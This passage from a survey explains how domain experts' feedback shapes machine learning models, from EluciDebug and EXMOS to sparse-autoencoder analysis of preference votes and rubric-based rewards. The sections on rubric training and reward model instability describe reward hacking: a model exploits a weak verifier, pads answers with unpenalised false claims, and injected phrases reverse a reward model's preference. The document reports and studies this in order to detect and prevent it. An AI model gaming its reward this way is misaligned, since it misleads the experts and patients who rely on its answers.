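The same calculation gives some evidence that seeing the reasons helped in itself. After an equal number of actions, the label-only group was never ahead, even with every word included. This suggests that people who had seen the program's reasons chose more useful messages to label.

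In the test of how the program works, people predicted where it would file 12 short messages and explained why. The group with explanations scored 52% higher. Most of that difference came from words with no obvious link to the topic, on which they scored 6.8 out of 8 and the other group scored 2.8. But they had a chart of the important words during the test, so some of them may have read the answers off it. Both groups did badly on the effect of folder size, scoring 1.8 and 0.6 out of 8, even though the full program displayed the folder sizes in every explanation. People who scored higher on the test tended to train more accurate classifiers, but the correlation was only 0.28.

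### Nurses and a diabetes model

*EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) used a task that, unlike sorting sports messages, draws on professional knowledge. The researchers recruited nurses, paramedics, healthcare assistants and trainees who had cared for diabetes patients. The study's model predicted diabetes from eight measurements using a *random forest*, a large collection of decision trees that vote on the answer. It had learned from the records of 768 women, and this data had known faults, including outliers and an abnormally high number of zeros.

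Seventy participants had 15 minutes to raise the model's accuracy, which started at 80%. They could drop a measurement, exclude patients outside a chosen range or let software repair faults in the data, and the model then retrained. Everyone had the same tools, but the explanations differed by group. One group saw explanations of the data, such as the spread of each measurement, warnings about extreme values and an overall quality score. Another saw explanations of the model, which ranked the measurements by importance and listed rules that approximated its decisions. A third group saw both.

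| | Data explanations (25 people) | Model explanations (27) | Both (18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual changes that beat the starting accuracy | 64% | 46% | 75% |
| Automatic repairs that beat the starting accuracy | 43% | 34% | 59% |

The group with both kinds of explanation finished with significantly higher accuracy than either of the others, which did not differ significantly from each other. Bhattacharya and colleagues report that 59.25% of the people with data explanations improved the model, compared with 40% of those with model explanations. However, the data group had 25 people and the model group had 27, so these percentages give whole numbers of people only if they are swapped.

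Interviews with 30 other healthcare workers help show why data explanations might help. Sixteen found that explanations of the model were not enough on their own. They already had views about which measurements matter in diabetes, and a ranking gave them nothing to act on. One saw the accuracy rise after a change and said, "I don't understand why the accuracy is higher". Another noticed the zeros in the data, a kind of error that an expert can recognise and correct, and concluded that the system was probably at fault, not the patients.

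The choice of tools may have favoured this result. Participants in EXMOS could correct the model only by changing the data, so explanations of the data showed them things they could change. An importance ranking might have been more useful to someone who could edit the model's curves or rules.

EXMOS also had no group without explanations, so it can't show that explanations are better than none. Bhattacharya and colleagues recruited 92 people but excluded 22 who left questions or tasks unfinished. If the three groups started out the same size, the one with both kinds of explanation lost about 13 people, more than the other two together. Its members also reported a significantly heavier workload, so the 18 who remained may have been unusually persistent.

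Experience may also matter. Of the 70 participants, 63 were under 30. *An Explanatory Model Steering System for Collaboration between Domain Experts and AI* (2024) adds a third study, bringing the total to 174 healthcare workers. It reports that more experienced workers were more confident and effective when they changed the data by hand, but gives no figures.

### Corrections that chase a score

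EXMOS participants were trying to raise the model's accuracy on its test data. They could make as many changes as they liked in the time allowed and keep whichever version scored best. This can produce an apparent gain even if the model has not really improved.

Suppose a person can see a model's score on 200 cases and tries 20 changes that are useless on average. Each change is equally likely to fix one of the 200 cases or spoil one. If she keeps the changes that raise the score and undoes the others, the model will get about ten more cases right, a gain of five percentage points, but it will be no better than before on new patients.

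In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) guarded against this by splitting their data three ways. They trained the model on one part, showed participants its score on another after every change, and kept the third for a final test. The participants, 25 machine learning practitioners, added and removed words and phrases in a model that classified texts as positive or negative.

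On average, their edits didn't improve the model. The effect of each person's edits looked largely random, and even those who ended up with a better model saw its performance rise and fall along the way. Wu and colleagues then simulated several editing strategies with different datasets, learning algorithms and amounts of training data, and again found no significant improvement. Edits helped in a few cases, but those models were still poor afterwards.

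Wu and colleagues blame *local decisions*, which people make with partial information. Someone who sees "sick" mislead the model about an enthusiastic review may delete the word without seeing the complaints in which it was the best clue. The side effect on "player" in the hockey example is a small case of the same problem. *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (2017) addresses a related risk. People who see the training data may notice an accidental pattern in it and pass it back to the model as if it were their own knowledge.

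These results don't contradict those from EluciDebug, where the model was trained on only ten messages. A person who knows that "goalie" means hockey can give such a model information that its data don't contain, but a model trained on thousands of reviews has already learned from them how "awful" is used. Wu and colleagues mention earlier work by Raghavan and colleagues, who found that choosing words helped, but with at most 50 training documents.

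The choice of test data also affects whether a benefit shows up. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe a 2016 experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues in which crowdworkers looked at LIME explanations for ten predictions and marked words that should not have counted. The researchers deleted those words from the training data and retrained the model, which generalised better after each of three rounds. The data came from online discussion groups and contained many accidental clues, such as one author's punctuation habits. Removing such clues can look useless or even harmful on a test set from the same source, as it did with the sugar beet leaves. Wu and colleagues' final test used held-out data from the same source as the training data, so it could have missed such a benefit.

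Wu and colleagues suggest that people could still teach the model by judging the quality of its training data and the pattern of its errors, instead of making decisions about single words. The zeros in the diabetes data are a good example of what they have in mind.

### Frustration without a way to correct

Seeing a model's reasons can also make people less happy with it. In *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues asked 180 crowdworkers to imagine sorting their boss's email with the help of a model. The model was trained on only 16 messages about hockey and baseball and was right about 76% of the time. Each person reviewed 20 messages, five of which the model had got wrong.

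Half the participants saw the three most influential words highlighted in each message. Within each half, some had no way to respond, some could correct the model's label, and some could name three words that it should use. The table shows how many people in each group of about 30 agreed that they would find the model frustrating to use.

| | No way to respond | Could correct labels | Could name words |
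|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 27% | 23% |
| Explanation | 73% | 62% | 48% |

People were most frustrated when they saw the model's reasons but couldn't respond to them. Even among people who could respond, those who saw the reasons were more frustrated than those who didn't. This isn't necessarily a bad result, because some distrust is reasonable when a model gets a quarter of its answers wrong.

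In a second experiment with 180 people, the model was right about 95% of the time. Participants were less frustrated, and explanations had a different effect. People trusted the model less when researchers asked them to name useful words without showing them which words it already used.

With the weaker model, at least 93% of every group said that being able to give feedback would be important. In both experiments, people generally expected the model to improve, including those who had given it no feedback. But the researchers never used anyone's feedback to change the model, because they wanted to measure reactions to explanations separately from the effects of retraining. The experiments therefore show how people felt about the model but not how well they taught it. They also suggest that teachers may assume a model is learning from them when it isn't.

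### Anchoring, order and workload

An expert who sees the model's answer before giving her own may shift towards it, which psychologists call *anchoring*. This matters more in teaching than in everyday use. A doctor who wrongly accepts a model's answer makes one mistake, but if her answer is also a training label, it trains the model on its own error.

Ghai and colleagues (2021) asked people to label cases that a model had selected. Some saw no prediction from the model, some saw its prediction, and some saw the prediction with an explanation. Explanations helped people judge how far to trust the model and encouraged richer feedback, but they also anchored people to the model's predictions and added mental work.

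Whether explanations add to people's workload appears to depend on how much they have to read. Kulesza and colleagues found no sign that EluciDebug's explanations made the task feel harder. Bhattacharya and colleagues used the same questionnaire and found a clear increase in workload when people had both kinds of explanation. Some participants suggested showing a simple summary first, with details on request. Neither the extra work nor the extra information had a significant effect on how well people understood the diabetes model or how much they trusted it.

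The order in which people see a model's successes and failures could matter too. In a 2021 study, Nourani and colleagues found that people who saw correct answers early relied on the system too much, while those who saw errors early underestimated it. But their participants couldn't correct the system.

In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) tested order effects among people who could see a model's reasons. They showed 713 people blurred photographs, each with a box around the area that a model had supposedly used to detect a face. People had six seconds to confirm the box or move it to the right place. In the first experiment, everyone saw the same 40 images, and the box was correct in 60% of them. The model's accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed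 at 60% for a third.

The order had a small effect on how closely people agreed with the model and a small, inconsistent effect on the quality of their corrections, which was generally satisfactory. In the second experiment, where people worked through two sessions and believed that the model had been updated in between, the order had no effect on agreement. Pesenti and colleagues conclude that order effects are not a significant problem for this kind of teaching.

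That is reassuring for tasks in which the teacher can see the right answer. However, the model was fictitious, and almost anyone can recognise a face, even a blurred one. A doctor looking at a faint shadow on an X-ray has more reason to defer to a model that has been right on the previous cases.

### When the explanation is slightly wrong

So far, the explanations of single answers have mostly been accurate. A naive Bayes classifier is easy to explain accurately because its answer is a product of word probabilities. For larger models, a heatmap may highlight roughly the right place or the wrong one.

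In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the correctness of an explanation affects people's understanding. They showed 200 people a series of wavy lines and asked them to predict which of two classes a simulated AI would choose. The AI's choice depended on whether one short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. The rest of the line was random, with other peaks and valleys of similar size. One of the four groups saw a heatmap that highlighted the stretch that mattered. For the other three, the researchers shifted the highlight to one side, so that it only partly covered that stretch.

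Participants practised on 20 lines, seeing the AI's choice after each one, and then predicted its choice on 20 more without help. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Overlap between heatmap and true region | Average correct predictions | People who could describe the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

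During practice, only the group with fully correct heatmaps averaged clearly above chance. In the final test, the group with 85% overlap also averaged well above 50%, and the difference between it and the fully correct group was inconclusive, so a small error may be tolerable. With 70% overlap, most of the benefit was gone, and nobody in the two lowest groups got more than 75% right.

Even perfect heatmaps didn't help everyone. Only 23 of the 51 people who had them got at least 80% right, and 11 of those 23 couldn't correctly describe the rule the AI used.

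People were also poor judges of their own understanding. In the groups with 70% and 55% overlap, 40% and 37% respectively agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with perfect heatmaps. An expert who made the same mistake could confidently correct a model they misunderstood.

Nobody taught the AI anything in this experiment, and Baer and colleagues chose a task in which prior knowledge was useless. A radiologist might notice that a highlighted area makes no medical sense. But she couldn't tell from the heatmap whether the model was really using that area or the heatmap was inaccurate, in which case she would be correcting a mistake the model hadn't made.

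### Seeing the reasons or having more to say

To test whether seeing a model's reasons improves teaching, researchers need to give everyone the same ways to correct the model, show explanations to only some people, and retrain the model on each person's feedback. The largest experiments omit at least one of these steps. Kulesza and colleagues took away the explanations and the word edits together. Bhattacharya and colleagues gave everyone explanations. Smith-Renner and colleagues varied explanations and feedback separately but never retrained the model. Ghai and colleagues came closer, and the benefits they emphasise are better-placed trust and richer feedback, not a more accurate model.

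Much of the gain in EluciDebug probably comes from the richer form of correction. A single edit to a word can replace several labels, and each participant made about 60 edits. More than half of the edits added words, and someone who knows hockey could have suggested "goalie" without seeing the program's reasons. But people need to see the program's word list to remove misleading words from it, and participants removed about seven of the ten original words. Experts can often supply missing knowledge without seeing the model's reasons, which are most useful for finding what it has wrongly learned.

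Few of these studies involved experts teaching their own subject. Bhattacharya and colleagues recruited people with professional knowledge, but most were early in their careers. Participants in the other studies judged sports messages, the tone of a text, faces or meaningless curves. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, citing Ghai and colleagues, say that researchers favour text classification because lay people can easily understand the explanations and respond to them. Specialists might notice errors that lay people would miss, but their knowledge may be harder to express. A list of words captures the difference between hockey and baseball much better than the difference between a skin fold and a collapsed lung.

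The models were also small. The ones taught by real people included a naive Bayes classifier with a short list of words and a random forest with eight measurements. Of the 15 studies of language-processing models in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's survey, four simulated the person, and only two used pre-trained language models. Those two used BERT or a close relative, which are tiny compared with today's chatbots.

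## How can experts see what their feedback teaches a language model?

Suppose a cardiologist compares two answers to a question about chest pain. One tells the reader to call an ambulance and is written as a numbered list. The other suggests rest and is written as a friendly paragraph. She picks the first because it advises calling an ambulance, but her vote doesn't record that reason. A reward model trained on many such votes could learn to favour urgent advice, numbered lists or a brisk tone. If these always occur together in the answers she prefers, they all predict her votes equally well, as the lung and the hospital's printed mark both predicted the labels in the X-ray example.

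More votes don't help if the answers keep following the same pattern. Some preference datasets take every preferred answer from one model and every rejected answer from another. If the first model uses lists in 80% of its medical answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points whether the dataset has a thousand pairs or a million. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) shows that such a gap is constant within each subject area, so more data doesn't average it out.

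An expert can act on such a pattern only if she knows it exists, and she would struggle to spot it by reading thousands of pairs one at a time.

### Turning votes into a list of features

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding these patterns without guessing them in advance. The method first converts each answer into an *embedding*, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the text's meaning. It then subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's to get a new list, $e$, which describes how the two answers differ. People can't read $e$ directly because each number mixes many properties of the text.

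A sparse autoencoder rewrites $e$ in a more readable form. It has two parts:

$$z = S(W_1 e + b_1), \qquad \hat{e} = W_2 z + b_2$$

The encoder, on the left, multiplies $e$ by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies $S$, which sets all but the largest values to zero. The values that remain in $z$ are the active features. The decoder, on the right, uses them to rebuild the original list as $\hat{e}$. Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimize the squared error $\|e - \hat{e}\|^2$. Since only a few features can be active for each pair, the error is lowest if each feature stands for a difference that recurs in many pairs.

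For example, imagine an embedding of only two numbers. Using more lists adds (1, 2) to it, and giving more warnings adds (2, −1). If one answer has two more units of each than another, their embeddings differ by (6, 2). Neither number can be interpreted alone, because lists and warnings affect both. A well-trained autoencoder would turn (6, 2) into a 2 for lists and a 2 for warnings.

Movva and colleagues train a separate autoencoder with 32 features for each dataset, and about four features are active for an average pair of answers. A feature is positive if answer A has more of the property it represents and negative if answer B does. Autoencoders trained on a language model's internal activations often have tens of thousands of features, but two answers to the same question differ in far fewer ways.

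To name each feature, the software takes five pairs with very high values for that feature and prompts a language model to describe what distinguishes the two answers. It collects five candidate names this way and tests each on 300 other pairs. A second language model picks the answer in each pair that better fits the name. The name's *fidelity* is the correlation between these picks and the feature's values, and the software keeps the best name if its correlation is statistically significant.

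On average, about 20 of the 32 features in a dataset got a name that passed. The test is fairly easy to pass, since a correlation of about 0.18 is enough with 300 pairs and 32 features. The average correlation over all features was 0.33. An expert should treat a name as a hint and read some of the pairs behind it, as Movva and colleagues also recommend.

The last step is to find out which features predict the votes. For each feature $j$, the method fits a logistic regression:

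$$\Pr(y = 1) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the person chose answer A, and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. The constant $\alpha$ captures any general tendency to choose A. The difference in word count is $\ell$, and $\gamma$ is its effect, so $\beta_j$ measures how strongly the feature predicts the vote among pairs with the same difference in length. The formula includes length because people often prefer longer answers, and many features correlate with length.

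In one dataset, $\beta$ was −0.37 for writing in paragraphs instead of lists. Movva and colleagues rescale each feature so that one unit is one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation. Increasing this feature by one unit therefore multiplies an answer's odds of winning by $e^{-0.37}$, or 0.69. An answer that would otherwise win half the time wins about 41% of the time.

### What the votes can show and what they do show

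If both answers in every pair told the reader to call an ambulance, the cardiologist's votes couldn't show that she values this advice. Movva and colleagues therefore distinguish *measurable preferences*, the features that differ between the answers in a pair, from *expressed preferences*, the features that predict which answer people choose.

Two of their datasets show how much the choice of answers matters. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values, which differed more in content. A person could therefore teach a model different things in the two projects without changing her views.

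The method can find which preferences a set of response pairs can measure before anyone judges them. Developers could first show a doctor the list of features, and she could point out that the responses in each pair differ in politeness but hardly ever in whether they mention side effects. Discovering this after she has judged 5,000 pairs would be much more expensive.

Movva and colleagues studied expressed preferences in seven datasets and focused on five. The table gives the estimated change in an answer's chance of winning when it has a given feature, with length held constant.

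| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, a website where users compare models | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| HH-RLHF, a collection on helpful and harmless answers | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 points |
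| Reddit, where the votes come from the site's users | Uses informal language or slang | +7 points |

The sustainability result shows how a reasonable vote can teach the wrong lesson. One person asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer said sustainability should come first. The annotators probably rejected these answers because sustainability wasn't relevant to the question. Hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation, since about 75% of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. But a reward model could still learn to penalize mentions of sustainability everywhere, including in answers to questions about the environment. Likewise, a doctor who rejects answers that bring up a rare disease in ordinary cases could teach a model not to mention it when it's relevant.

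The penalty for uncertainty in HH-RLHF is also a concern in medicine, where the best reply is often a question. A doctor would want a model to ask about allergies before it suggests a drug, but someone who wants an answer may prefer a model that doesn't ask questions.

The features explain a good part of the votes. Movva and colleagues compared them with a reward model that reads the full text, using the same AUROC measure as the X-ray studies. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The figure ranged from 93% on LMArena to 30% on HH-RLHF, where a person who read the feature list would miss most of what a reward model can learn.

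Some annotators in Community Alignment explained why they preferred an answer, which allowed a more direct check. In a sample of 5,000 pairs, a language model judged that 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the four most active features, compared with 33% for four randomly chosen inactive features. The features therefore capture some of the reasons annotators were aware of, although chance could account for more than half of the matches.

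### Correcting the votes

Once a feature has revealed a bad pattern, developers can find the pairs responsible for it. On LMArena, high values of the refusal feature identified pairs in which one model had correctly refused a harmful request and the other had complied. Users overwhelmingly voted for the model that complied. Movva and colleagues reversed the votes on up to 1,000 of these pairs and retrained a reward model.

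The original reward model scored 8.9% on a safety test on which guessing would score 25%, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. After the change, it scored 46.2%, a gain of about 37 percentage points. Scores on other abilities, such as mathematics and following instructions, did not clearly change. The new reward model still got more than half of the safety test wrong, and the researchers didn't use it to train a language model.

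Reversing votes in bulk also assumes that nearly all of them were wrong. That is plausible when the requests are for help with a crime. In medicine, a model that refuses to discuss a drug overdose may be turning away a nurse who needs the antidote or someone who wants to poison a relative. An expert would therefore have to read the pairs before anyone reversed her votes.

The method can also describe one person's votes. Across Community Alignment, people on average disliked paragraphs, but they disagreed about this more than about any other feature, and the researchers estimate that 18% preferred them. When the researchers adjusted this one preference using up to 16 of a person's conversations, they predicted that person's other votes slightly better. The same calculation could show an expert what her own feedback teaches, and she could then say which parts she intended.

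The regression behind such a profile finds correlations, so a feature in it may only accompany what she valued. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn even from a feature that didn't cause anyone's choice, so the list is more useful as a warning than as an account of her reasons.

The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, which is a bigger problem for domain experts. Embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct, and correctness may decide the votes on such questions. An answer that recommends 5 mg of a drug and one that recommends 50 mg have very similar embeddings, but the difference could kill a patient. A doctor might learn that she votes for lists and reassurance but see no sign that she also votes for the right dose.

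No domain experts tested the features either. Three outside machine learning researchers judged 47 of them and found all of them easy to interpret and 41 helpful, but a cardiologist might have found the same list too general to act on.

### Looking inside the reward model

A list of patterns in the votes doesn't show which ones a reward model learned, so other researchers apply sparse autoencoders to the reward model's internal numbers. *SAFER* (2025) compares how active each feature is on preferred and rejected answers, then asks a language model whether the features with the largest differences relate to safety.

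*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) removes the later layers of a language model and calculates the score directly from the features of an earlier layer, so developers can trace each score to those features. If an answer about chest pain got 2.0 points for its headings and 1.2 for its warning, a doctor could see that the scoring was wrong.

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) use features to make a reward model much smaller. They select 128 features that are active more often in preferred answers and 128 that are active more often in rejected ones. They then measure how strongly an answer matches each feature, and a small network turns the 256 numbers into a score. Training adjusts less than 1% as many weights as usual. With about 1,000 labelled examples, the model matched or beat most of the larger reward models they tested. A model this small could be retrained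 quickly enough to bring back some of the short rounds of interactive machine learning. But the small network can combine the features in complicated ways, so its scores are harder to trace than a simple sum.

Features can also expose mistakes that an expert would find absurd. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that correctly preferred 2 August 1776 to 4 July 1776 as the date the Declaration of Independence was signed. The researchers then added a sentence to the wrong answer saying it was helpful and safe, and a sentence to the right answer warning that it might be misleading. The reward model reversed its preference, although a person who knew the date would have ignored both sentences. Such edits activate an unusual set of features, so a classifier can detect them, and suppressing those features reduces the errors without retraining the reward model.

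### What preference training changes in the language model

The language model that trains on preferences may learn something different again. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) made this learning visible by freezing a language model and training only a small add-on, which could strengthen or weaken the features of a sparse autoencoder at one layer. Everything the model learned from the preference data therefore had to pass through features that software had already described in words.

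They then switched off the add-on's changes to one group of features at a time and measured how much the preference loss rose. One group concerned style, such as punctuation and lists, and the other concerned ideas such as honesty, safety and ethics.

| | Model with 2 billion weights | Model with 9 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with all changes | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Loss without changes to honesty and safety features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
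| Loss without changes to style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Effect of a style feature relative to an honesty or safety feature | About 37 times | Nearly 6 times |

In both models, the add-on reduced the loss mostly by changing style. When the researchers retrained the add-on without access to the style features, the smaller model's score on a truthfulness test rose from 56 to 60, and the larger model's rose by less than a point.

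These results fit the worry about the cardiologist's numbered lists, but I wouldn't take them as describing ordinary preference training. The add-on badly damaged the models: the larger one's score on school mathematics fell from 76% to 0%, and its win rate in a general comparison of answers fell from 35% to 0.2%. Ordinary training on the same kind of data didn't harm the model's mathematics, so that training probably works differently from the add-on. The experiment still shows that a model can score well on preference data largely by changing its style.

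### When the name of a feature is wrong

All of these methods depend on names that language models usually write and other language models check. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (Nagilla, Manta and Jameson, 2026) shows how easily a name can mislead. It describes features that seemed to separate good reasoning from bad but mostly showed whether the model had finished its solution. The final answer was in a box in 99% of the good solutions, compared with 69% of the bad ones. Together with length and whether the reasoning had a proper end, this was enough to separate the two groups fairly well.

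In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined how common bad feature names are. They gave three interpretability researchers a program for checking the 16,384 features of an autoencoder for a language model. For each feature, the program showed texts that activated it, names from three language models and automatic scores for those names. The researchers labelled some features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest.

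Between 45% and 51% of the features had names that fitted by this method. Most of the others were active on texts with nothing in common, so no name could have been right. Some failures were visible only when two features appeared side by side. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. The "state" feature had an accurate name, but a user who suppressed it to remove a concept would have removed only an arbitrary piece of that concept.

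Automatic scoring missed most of these problems. Kim and colleagues checked the scores against careful labels for 233 features, which one team member had made with help from a language model. Of the features with no coherent pattern, automatic scoring rated 58% as well explained and only 10% as incoherent. The three researchers correctly identified 67% to 87%.

The exact share of good names is uncertain, though, because each researcher gave a final label to only about 100 features by hand, and the classifier labelled the rest poorly. Even the combined judgements of all three scored only 0.62 out of 1 for agreement with the careful labels, averaged over five categories. But all three researchers independently found that features without a pattern were the most common failure.

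One of them usually read the suggested names before the example texts and later had to reverse three decisions. The other two looked at the texts first and didn't have this problem. This is another case of anchoring, so it would be sensible to hide a feature's name until the expert has read some examples.

Short lists are also quicker to check. The researchers took 45 to 56 seconds to judge whether a feature's names fitted. At that pace, checking all 16,384 features would take more than 200 hours. Checking the 32 features that Movva and colleagues find in a dataset would take about half an hour, which a busy doctor could reasonably manage.

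### Writing the reasons down

An expert can avoid some of this detective work by stating her reasons in a rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe how a rubric becomes a reward. Each question has its own list of criteria. Criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. A language model, the *verifier*, reads the answer and sets $g_k$ to 1 if the criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

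$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The cardiologist might write three criteria for the question about chest pain.

| Criterion | Weight | Does it hold? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the reader to call an ambulance | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Names both arm pain and breathlessness as warning signs | 3 | No, only arm pain | 0 |
| Recommends a prescription drug | −2 | No | 2 |

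The answer gets 7 points out of 10, so its reward is 0.7. Training then uses this reward where RLHF would use the reward model's score.

Grading answers against written criteria gives the expert a much clearer view of what she is teaching the model than a preference does. The model gets no reward for numbered lists unless she includes them in the criteria, and if its reward rises, she can see which criteria it has started to meet. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a medical benchmark that grades models this way. Human graders can still disagree over whether an answer meets a criterion.

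But training rewards the model according to the verifier's judgment, which can differ from the expert's. If the verifier fails to apply the word "both" in the second criterion, the answer above gets full marks, and the reward doesn't teach the model about breathlessness.

### Full marks for a bad answer

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often such mistakes get into training. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on medical and science questions, once with a weak verifier and once with a strong one. Every 25 training steps, they had three of the most capable language models check the criteria that the verifier had newly started to credit. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three rejected it.

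With the weak verifier, the share of wrong credits in medicine rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The model's score on HealthBench, which wasn't used in training, improved at first with both verifiers. With the weak one, the score peaked at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. An expert who saw only the training reward would have thought the model was still learning from her feedback.

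The two verifiers made the same kinds of mistake, in nearly the same proportions. In 36% of the mistakes, a criterion required several things and the answer supplied only some, as in the breathlessness example. In 35%, the verifier gave credit for something the answer only implied or left unsupported. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. Experts can make the first kind less likely by splitting a criterion in two. The cardiologist could list arm pain and breathlessness separately, so a partial answer would get partial credit.

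A better verifier can't fix an incomplete rubric. Even with the strong verifier used in training, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model to the original, while judges who compared the answers without a rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

The design of the rubrics probably explains much of this. All the criteria in these datasets had positive weights, so the model could raise its score by saying more and lost no points for adding a false claim. In the chest pain example, an answer could meet every criterion, add that heart attacks never happen to people under 40, and still score 10 out of 10. The cardiologist would object to that sentence immediately, but she didn't think to forbid it, and no rubric can list every possible error.

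Language models judged this comparison, so it doesn't prove that doctors would prefer the original answers. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the three models against human graders and found about as much agreement as HealthBench reports between humans. But that check only covered grading on single criteria, and judging the overall quality of a medical answer is harder.

They also propose a way to check, without an outside judge, whether a model is still learning the rubric. They put the rubric in the model's instructions, have it write ten answers to each question, and compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the model learns what the rubric asks for. In all four training runs, this measure closely followed the marks from the three stronger models, and with the weak verifier it stopped improving at about the right time. It can show that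 learning has stalled but not that the rubric is missing a criterion, because it compares the model only with the rubric it was given.

Other researchers have tried to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the example of a model that opens every answer with a neat bulleted summary, which satisfies the criterion "well-organized" whatever the summary contains. The method leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the model is rewarded less reliably for such a trick. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the rubric during training in response to the model's answers.

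An expert could also use Movva and colleagues' method to look for what her rubric has missed. The method works on any pairs of answers, so developers could pair each answer from before training with one from afterwards and show her the features that changed most. If the trained model made many more claims per answer, she could check some of them and add a criterion that penalises false claims.

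## Can the lessons be seen and changed while training is under way?

Developers usually correct a language model by training it, testing it, adjusting the data or the reward, and training it again. An expert can study her votes before a run and test the model after it, but she can't step in while the weights are changing. If the model picks up a bad habit early, she finds out only when the run is over.

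In February 2026, Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposed *intentional design*, which means examining each update as it happens and choosing which of its lessons the model keeps. Goodfire is an American company that develops *interpretability* tools, which help people work out what a model's internal numbers represent. The company wants developers to correct the model throughout training, rather than follow the usual cycle of letting a run finish and then checking the result.

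### What one text would teach

Goodfire's demonstration uses a text in which a model does simple arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes the model better at arithmetic but also teaches it to talk like a pirate all the time. To separate these lessons, the company compared the gradient with the named features of a sparse autoencoder.

For each word $t$ of the text, training can compute a gradient $g_t$, which gives the change in the loss if each internal number rose slightly. Each feature $f$ has a direction $d_f$, the pattern it adds to the internal numbers when it is active, and an activation $a_{f,t}$, which measures how active it is at that word. The feature's score over a text of $T$ words is

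$$s_f = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{f,t}\,(d_f \cdot g_t)$$

The dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A negative score means a stronger feature would lower the loss, so training will tend to strengthen it.

Suppose a model has only two internal numbers and the text has two words. The direction for arithmetic is (1, 0), and the direction for pirate speech is (0, 1).

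| Word | Gradient | Arithmetic: activation and product | Pirate speech: activation and product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Seven" | (−0.6, −0.1) | 4, −2.4 | 1, −0.1 |
| "Matey" | (−0.2, −0.5) | 2, −0.4 | 3, −1.5 |
| Average product | | −1.4 | −0.8 |

This text would strengthen both features, the arithmetic one more than the pirate speech one. The list for Goodfire's real text also included "transitional phrases beginning with So" and "encouraging and positive language", which have little to do with either lesson.

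Such a list can miss features that training would later switch on, because a feature that is inactive throughout the text scores zero. The score also describes the pull on the numbers the model computes as it processes the text, while the training update changes the model's weights. Goodfire itself calls the method "somewhat hacky".

The names on the list may be wrong too, as Kim and colleagues found for about half of the features they checked. Some recent work is more encouraging. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, examined 500 random neurons (the individual units of a network) in an early language model. He estimates that about 70% have one main meaning, whereas in 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture this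 way, because a neuron with a harmless meaning could do something different in combination with others.

### From a remark to a change in the weights

Goodfire imagines a user who says, "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate". Software would find the features whose names match the remark and remove the changes to those features from the update, while keeping the changes that teach arithmetic. It could also reverse the changes it finds, so that training on pirate speech teaches the model to avoid it. The cardiologist could likewise say that she chose an answer for its advice about the ambulance and not for its numbered list.

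This would make it easier to turn an expert's remark into changes in the weights. Goodfire admits there are other ways to deal with pirate speech, such as generating arithmetic solutions in ordinary English. Its proposal is attractive because it would work on each example during training, without new data.

Goodfire says that removing a lesson by deleting its direction from the gradient before each update eventually fails, because training on the data still reinforces pirate speech and the model learns another way to produce it.

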